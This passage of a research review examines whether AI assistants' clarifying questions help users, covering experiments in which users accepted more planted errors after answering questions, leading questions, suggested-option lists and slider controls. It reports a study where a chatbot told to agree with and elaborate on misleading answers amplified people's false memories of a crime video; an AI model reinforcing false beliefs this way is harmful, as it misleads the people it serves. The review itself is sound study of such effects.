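No study seems to have randomly assigned novices and experts to an assistant that asks clarifying questions or one that doesn't, and reported how much each group gained. *Dango* comes closest, because it varied the questions and recorded people's experience, but it doesn't report results by experience separately for each version. The claim that novices gain most is therefore based on reasoning and on studies of related problems.

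A proper test would need enough novices to compare the two groups, and someone other than the participants to judge the results. If researchers measured only satisfaction, a novice pleased with a faulty letter would count as a success. They would also have to record how often people answered "not sure" and how often they guessed, since a novice's wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

Researchers have studied chatbot novices even less. In Tix's larger study, only five of the 65 people had never used generative AI. In Google's final study, about 20 of the 130 participants (15%) had never used a chatbot. Neither study reports these novices' results separately, so we don't know whether first-time users find the questions helpful or confusing, or overlook them.

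## Does being asked give people more control?

The tenant can have control over her letter in three ways. The letter can follow her preferences, for example by asking for a repair because she wants one. She can set the agenda by deciding what she and the model discuss and which options are open. And she can check the letter and reject it if it is wrong. Clarifying questions affect these three differently. In the experiment that measured them most directly, people who had answered clarifying questions made fewer requests about their preferences, but they also spent less time on the model's answers and accepted more faulty ones.

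### Feeling in charge

People often say that being asked questions makes them feel more in control, but the studies are small. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, tested a program that asks questions before it makes an image, story or video. Eight people from the researchers' own institution used it for half an hour. All eight said the questions gave them more agency (the sense of controlling their actions and the results) than their usual AI tools did, and seven said the same about control. But nobody tried a version without questions, so they were comparing the program with their memories of other tools.

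*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) randomly assigned 28 people to one of two assistants that could change the posts in a social media feed. One assistant opened the conversation by describing the feed and offering a few choices. The other displayed "How can I help you?" and waited. On scales from 1 to 7, people reported more agency with the assistant that offered choices (5.43 against 4.07). Their ratings of control were only slightly higher (5.14 against 4.89), and that difference could be due to chance.

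The agency scale included whether people felt they were exploring actively, while the control scale included whether they could change direction at any time. People therefore felt more active but not clearly more able to change direction. However, half of those with the waiting assistant hadn't opened the chat after five minutes, so it had given them little control by then. Some later said they hadn't known what to say.

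Suggested answers can also make people feel less in control. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) had 50 people play clients explaining a design project before meeting the designer. Some typed their answers and others chose from lists, and half had a conversational AI to guide them. The lists and the AI each made the clients' answers clearer but lowered the system's score for dependability, which reflects whether users find the system predictable and feel in control of it.

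Ratings like these don't show whether people actually have control. The tenant could feel in charge while approving a letter that leaves out something she asked for.

### Two questions before the answer

*Is That Clear?* measured both how people felt and what they accepted. Each of its 180 participants made three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds, a smart lock or a car; renting an apartment; planning a trip to New York; or arranging a dinner for friends. Each decision had three parts, each with a stated requirement and an open preference. For the smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the open preference was whether to fit the lock oneself or pay someone to do it.

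Half the participants answered two clarifying questions before they got an answer, and the other half answered none. Each question offered two options and listed an advantage and a drawback of each.

The researchers assembled the answers from prewritten paragraphs so that they could plant mistakes in them. Each participant got one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one. A faulty answer about the lock, for example, met the requirement that people could fit it themselves but included a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the mistake by comparing them with the answer. Even so, in a pilot with 21 people, only six spotted a broken requirement, and only one spotted a factual error.

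After reading each answer, participants either accepted it unchanged or marked the parts they wanted to change and wrote a request.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant understood what mattered to me (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Answers that led to a preference request (%) | 19 | 11 |
| Average time reviewing an answer (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0 |
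| Confidence in using the answer unchanged (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |
| Faulty answers in which the person named the fault (%) | 38 | 30 |

Every difference except the last is statistically significant. The drop in preference requests suggests the questions worked as intended. The assistant followed people's choices on the two matters it asked about, whereas people who got no questions received options picked at random. People in Google's health study also felt an assistant understood them better when it asked questions.

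But the questions didn't help people tell good answers from bad ones. People accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without questions and by a practically identical 24 points with them. With questions, they were more willing to accept any answer. They also spent less time reviewing correct answers (53.3 seconds with questions, 75.5 without), so the shorter reviews weren't only due to people skipping over mistakes.

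One group accepted more of what the assistant wrote, but a survey about trust would not have detected this, because the two groups' general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

Accepting answers more readily saves review time when the answers are right, so how much harm it does depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. In this experiment, two of every three answers contained a mistake, which is probably more than people would tolerate from a real product. The experiment also gave both groups the same number of faulty answers, whereas questions may prevent some mistakes in practice. If people accept 52% of faulty answers after questions and 39% without them, questions would have to cut the number of faulty answers by a quarter to keep the number of accepted faulty answers the same (0.75 × 52 = 39). They might achieve that for wrong guesses about what someone prefers.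 But the planted mistakes broke requirements the user had already stated, and asking about a preference does little to prevent those.

It is less clear whether people noticed fewer mistakes. They named the fault in 30% of faulty answers, down from 38%, and later said they had noticed 40% of the faults, down from 50%. Both drops could be due to chance.

Noticing a fault didn't always lead people to reject the paragraph either. They still kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the specific fault. When they said they had only suspected that something was wrong, they kept it 90% of the time, almost as often as when they said they had noticed nothing (92%). People gave these accounts after the researchers had explained the mistakes, so some may have misremembered what they noticed.

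### Less scrutiny for matters already discussed

Each person who answered questions saw one mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about and one in a part that it hadn't. They accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the mistake was in a part they had discussed, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also named the mistake less often when it was in a part they had discussed (23% against 37%). Without any questions, people accepted 39% of the faulty answers, so most of the increase came from mistakes in the parts that the assistant had asked about.

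Suppose the tenant says at the start that she needs the heating fixed by Friday. The model asks what she wants from her landlord, and she chooses a repair. The model then writes a letter requesting a repair within 28 days. She sees the repair she chose and may not notice the date.

The researchers offer two explanations. One uses Clark and Brennan's idea of grounding. When the assistant asks about something, gets a reply and visibly uses it, people may feel the matter is settled and see no need to check it again. The other is that people relax when they see their own preference in the answer, however the assistant learned of it.

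The experiment can't separate these explanations because the assistant always followed the reply when it asked a question and chose at random when it didn't. To separate them, researchers would need one assistant that asks and then ignores the reply, and another that follows a preference it learned some other way, such as from a form the person filled in a week earlier. If seeing one's own preference is enough to reduce checking, a chatbot that remembers what the tenant likes could make her check less without asking her anything.

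The researchers suspect that both explanations are partly right. A preference that appears in one paragraph doesn't easily explain why people felt less need to check the answer as a whole. They also consider whether people read faster because the questions had already introduced the topics. This could explain the shorter reviews, but not why people accepted more mistakes in the parts they had discussed.

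The experiment has several limits. The answers were all about 200 words long, nobody had to use the lock or live in the apartment, and most participants were regular AI users. The researchers supplied the requirements, and people may remember their own better than ones they have just read. Every planted mistake broke a requirement, and people might respond differently to invented facts or to an answer that contradicts what they have just told the assistant.

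### Who sets the agenda?

A model chooses what to ask about, and its wording can also suggest a reply. *SparkMe* (2026), which concerns AI systems that conduct research interviews, includes a five-point scale for how leading a question is. A strongly leading question introduces a new idea, presupposition or judgment that points to a particular answer, so it is unclear whether the reply reflects the person's own experience. A question at the other end uses only the person's own words or very general concepts.

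Asking the tenant "How much rent do you want back?" is leading because it assumes she wants money. "What would you like to happen with the heating?" is neutral, but someone new to the subject may not know that a lower rent is possible, and she won't learn it from that question. Clarifying questions are often useful because they bring up something new, so a model can't just aim for the most neutral wording. It can mention a lower rent as one possibility among several.

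The clearest evidence that a chatbot's leading questions can do harm comes from research on memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five was about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

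| How people got the misleading questions | False memories (% of the five details) |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8 |
| On a form | 21.6 |
| From a chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8 |
| From a chatbot that also commented on their replies | 36.4 |

The scripted chatbot did not lead to significantly more false memories than the form. The chatbot that commented led to more than either, because the researchers had told it to agree with people's replies and elaborate on them. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, it praised them and added more details. A week later, people in this group had about as many false memories as before (36.8%). People with less experience of chatbots were more likely to form false memories.

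This experiment was about facts rather than preferences, and the researchers set out to mislead people, but clarifying questions often ask for facts too. "When did you give your landlord written notice?" presupposes that the tenant gave written notice. If she replies with the date of a phone call and the model says "Good, so he had written notice on November 14", she may start to believe that she gave written notice, and the letter will rely on that claim. The model could avoid this by asking, "Have you told your landlord, and if so, how and when?"

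Lists of suggested answers also influence what people ask for. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, 14 people had an assistant that spoke first. Although they could type their own replies, 13 used only the offered options in the first round, and 11 used only those in the second. Of the nine who went on to a third round, four typed their own replies. The first list therefore matters most, because people see it when they know least about what else they could ask for.

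Designers can add to this influence. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends short but varied lists that put the most likely option first and, in some cases, preselect it. This saves people time, but it also gives the model's guess an advantage. If a chatbot preselects "a repair", a tenant in a hurry may confirm it without considering anything else, and the model's guess then looks like her decision. One way to make a list fairer is to include an option's drawbacks. In *Is That Clear?*, for example, the option to fit the smart lock oneself came with the warning that it would be "your problem if the door sticks".

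Some people feel that lists of options have steered them. Half of Wang and Pushkarna's participants felt strong ownership of what they had made, and the other half felt little. One participant who felt little ownership said the program had offered options at every step, and by the end they no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Others had different reasons, such as starting without a clear idea or disliking how companies train AI on artists' work.

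It is harder to test whether questions give people preferences they didn't have. Li and colleagues had some people answer GPT-4's questions and others write a paragraph about their preferences. To look for a shift in preferences, they compared how the two groups later judged the same test cases, such as whether they would read a certain article. Similar shares of each group said yes, so there was no sign that the questions had caused one.

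This is reassuring, but the conversations were short and the groups were small. The comparison would also miss changes that cancel out, such as questions pushing some people toward an article and others away from it.

People may also be glad to find a preference in a list. One person in the social media study said they would never have thought of asking for a surprise, but recognized it as exactly what they wanted once they saw the option. It is hard to tell afterward whether the list revealed a wish or created it. Researchers could randomly vary which options people see, then ask them again a few days later without a list. If the tenant wants compensation only when the list mentions it, and no longer wants it when asked again, the list probably created the wish.

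### Giving some of the control back

The simplest remedy is to let people skip questions. Wang and Pushkarna's program has a "You Decide" button for each question, so a user can leave the color scheme to the model but choose the mood. This lets users control how many decisions they make, but it doesn't let them raise a new subject. A model could invite new subjects by asking last, "Is there anything else this letter has to deal with?" Skipping works best alongside the template clause that makes the model list its assumptions.

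Users could also have a say in how the model asks. In *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (2025), 30 students used a chatbot that recommended academic material, and they did best at their task when they could switch between two conversational styles. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) simulates users with different preferences, such as no questions at all, questions only at the start, or a choice of set answers. It penalizes an agent for asking questions of a user who dislikes them. A real chatbot would first have to find out what its user prefers, perhaps through a setting.

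Wang and Pushkarna's program also shows its assumptions before it makes anything. It draws a diagram with solid borders around the things the user mentioned and dashed borders around those the model inferred. The user can edit both. Of six people who compared it with their usual tools, four rated the diagram higher for agency and two rated it lower. One person liked being able to confirm that a complex scene was as they pictured it, while another found the diagram hard to use because it didn't match how they were thinking. The tenant would probably find a short written list easier to use.

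However, a list of assumptions would not have exposed the planted mistakes in *Is That Clear?*. The answer already stated the two-week delivery, and people had to notice that it conflicted with the one-week limit. Catching this kind of mistake requires checking the answer against the stated requirements.

The researchers suggest that the assistant could check its answer more carefully on the matters it has asked about, since users check those least. It could also show which requirements it has checked, or follow the answer with a question that prompts the user to review them. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make users check it even less. They did not test any of these ideas.

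Giving people a way to check answers doesn't ensure that they check them well. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people relied too much on a chatbot even when they had tools for checking facts. Some accepted its answers without checking, and some checked by asking the same chatbot again. A warm tone also made people more likely to trust it when they were unsure. In *Is That Clear?*, every paragraph linked to its sources, yet participants opened sources for fewer than half of the answers. Opening them couldn't have revealed the planted mistakes anyway, because the paragraphs reported the sources accurately.

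A user could instead ask the model to set the requirements beside the result:

> Below the result, list every requirement I gave you. Next to each one, quote the words that meet it, or write "not met".

In the tenant's case, the list should show "repair by Friday" next to "within 28 days", making the mismatch hard to miss. This will probably work better than a general reminder to check, because people who only suspected a mistake usually left it in. But a model that missed the deadline when writing the letter may miss it again when making the list. The wording is also untested, and a neat list that appears to show every requirement met could discourage people from reading the letter.

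### Adjusting the answer directly

Another remedy gives people controls to adjust, so they don't have to describe every change in words. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Malleable Prompting, which lets the user turn words in a prompt into sliders, switches, menus or counters. If the tenant asks for "a firm letter in three paragraphs", she can make "firm" a slider and "three paragraphs" a counter, then change either one to get a new version. Clicking a control highlights the parts of the letter it influenced.

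For a slider, the program compares how likely the model is to write each possible next word with and without "firm" in the prompt. It then shrinks or enlarges the difference:

log p(x) = log p₀(x) + λ [log p₁(x) − log p₀(x)].

Here p₀ is the probability of the word x without "firm", p₁ is its probability with "firm", and λ is the slider's position, from 0 to 3. At 0, "firm" has no effect, and at 1 it has its normal effect. If "firm" normally raises the probability of "must" from 1% to 2%, moving the slider to 2 raises it to roughly 4%. The program needs access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers used a small open model, and the method won't work with most commercial chatbots.

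Twelve people tried to reproduce short texts that the researchers had written, both with the controls and with ordinary prompts. Each text had four features to match, such as its tone, format or intended reader. People matched an average of 3.61 features with the controls and 3.31 with ordinary prompts. They rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the controls and 4.08 without them. Their sense of control improved much more than their results did.

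All 12 people used chatbots daily, and the texts specified exactly what to aim for. When they later worked on their own writing, many liked the sliders for adjusting qualities such as warmth or formality. Written instructions like "a bit shorter" often lead to too large a change. Eight of the 12 still preferred an ordinary prompt for simple, well-defined tasks.

Even with these controls, the program still influences which preferences people consider. It can add preferences to a short prompt and fill the menus with alternatives. One participant said the menus offered more specific types of reader, such as junior or senior scholars, that they hadn't thought of. Participants found this helpful, but the program was again choosing which possibilities they saw.

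Zhang and colleagues did not compare the controls with clarifying questions, and they scored style, format and content rather than mistakes. Someone who has moved a slider several times might read each version more closely, or might feel that the letter is now their own and stop looking for errors, as people did after answering questions.
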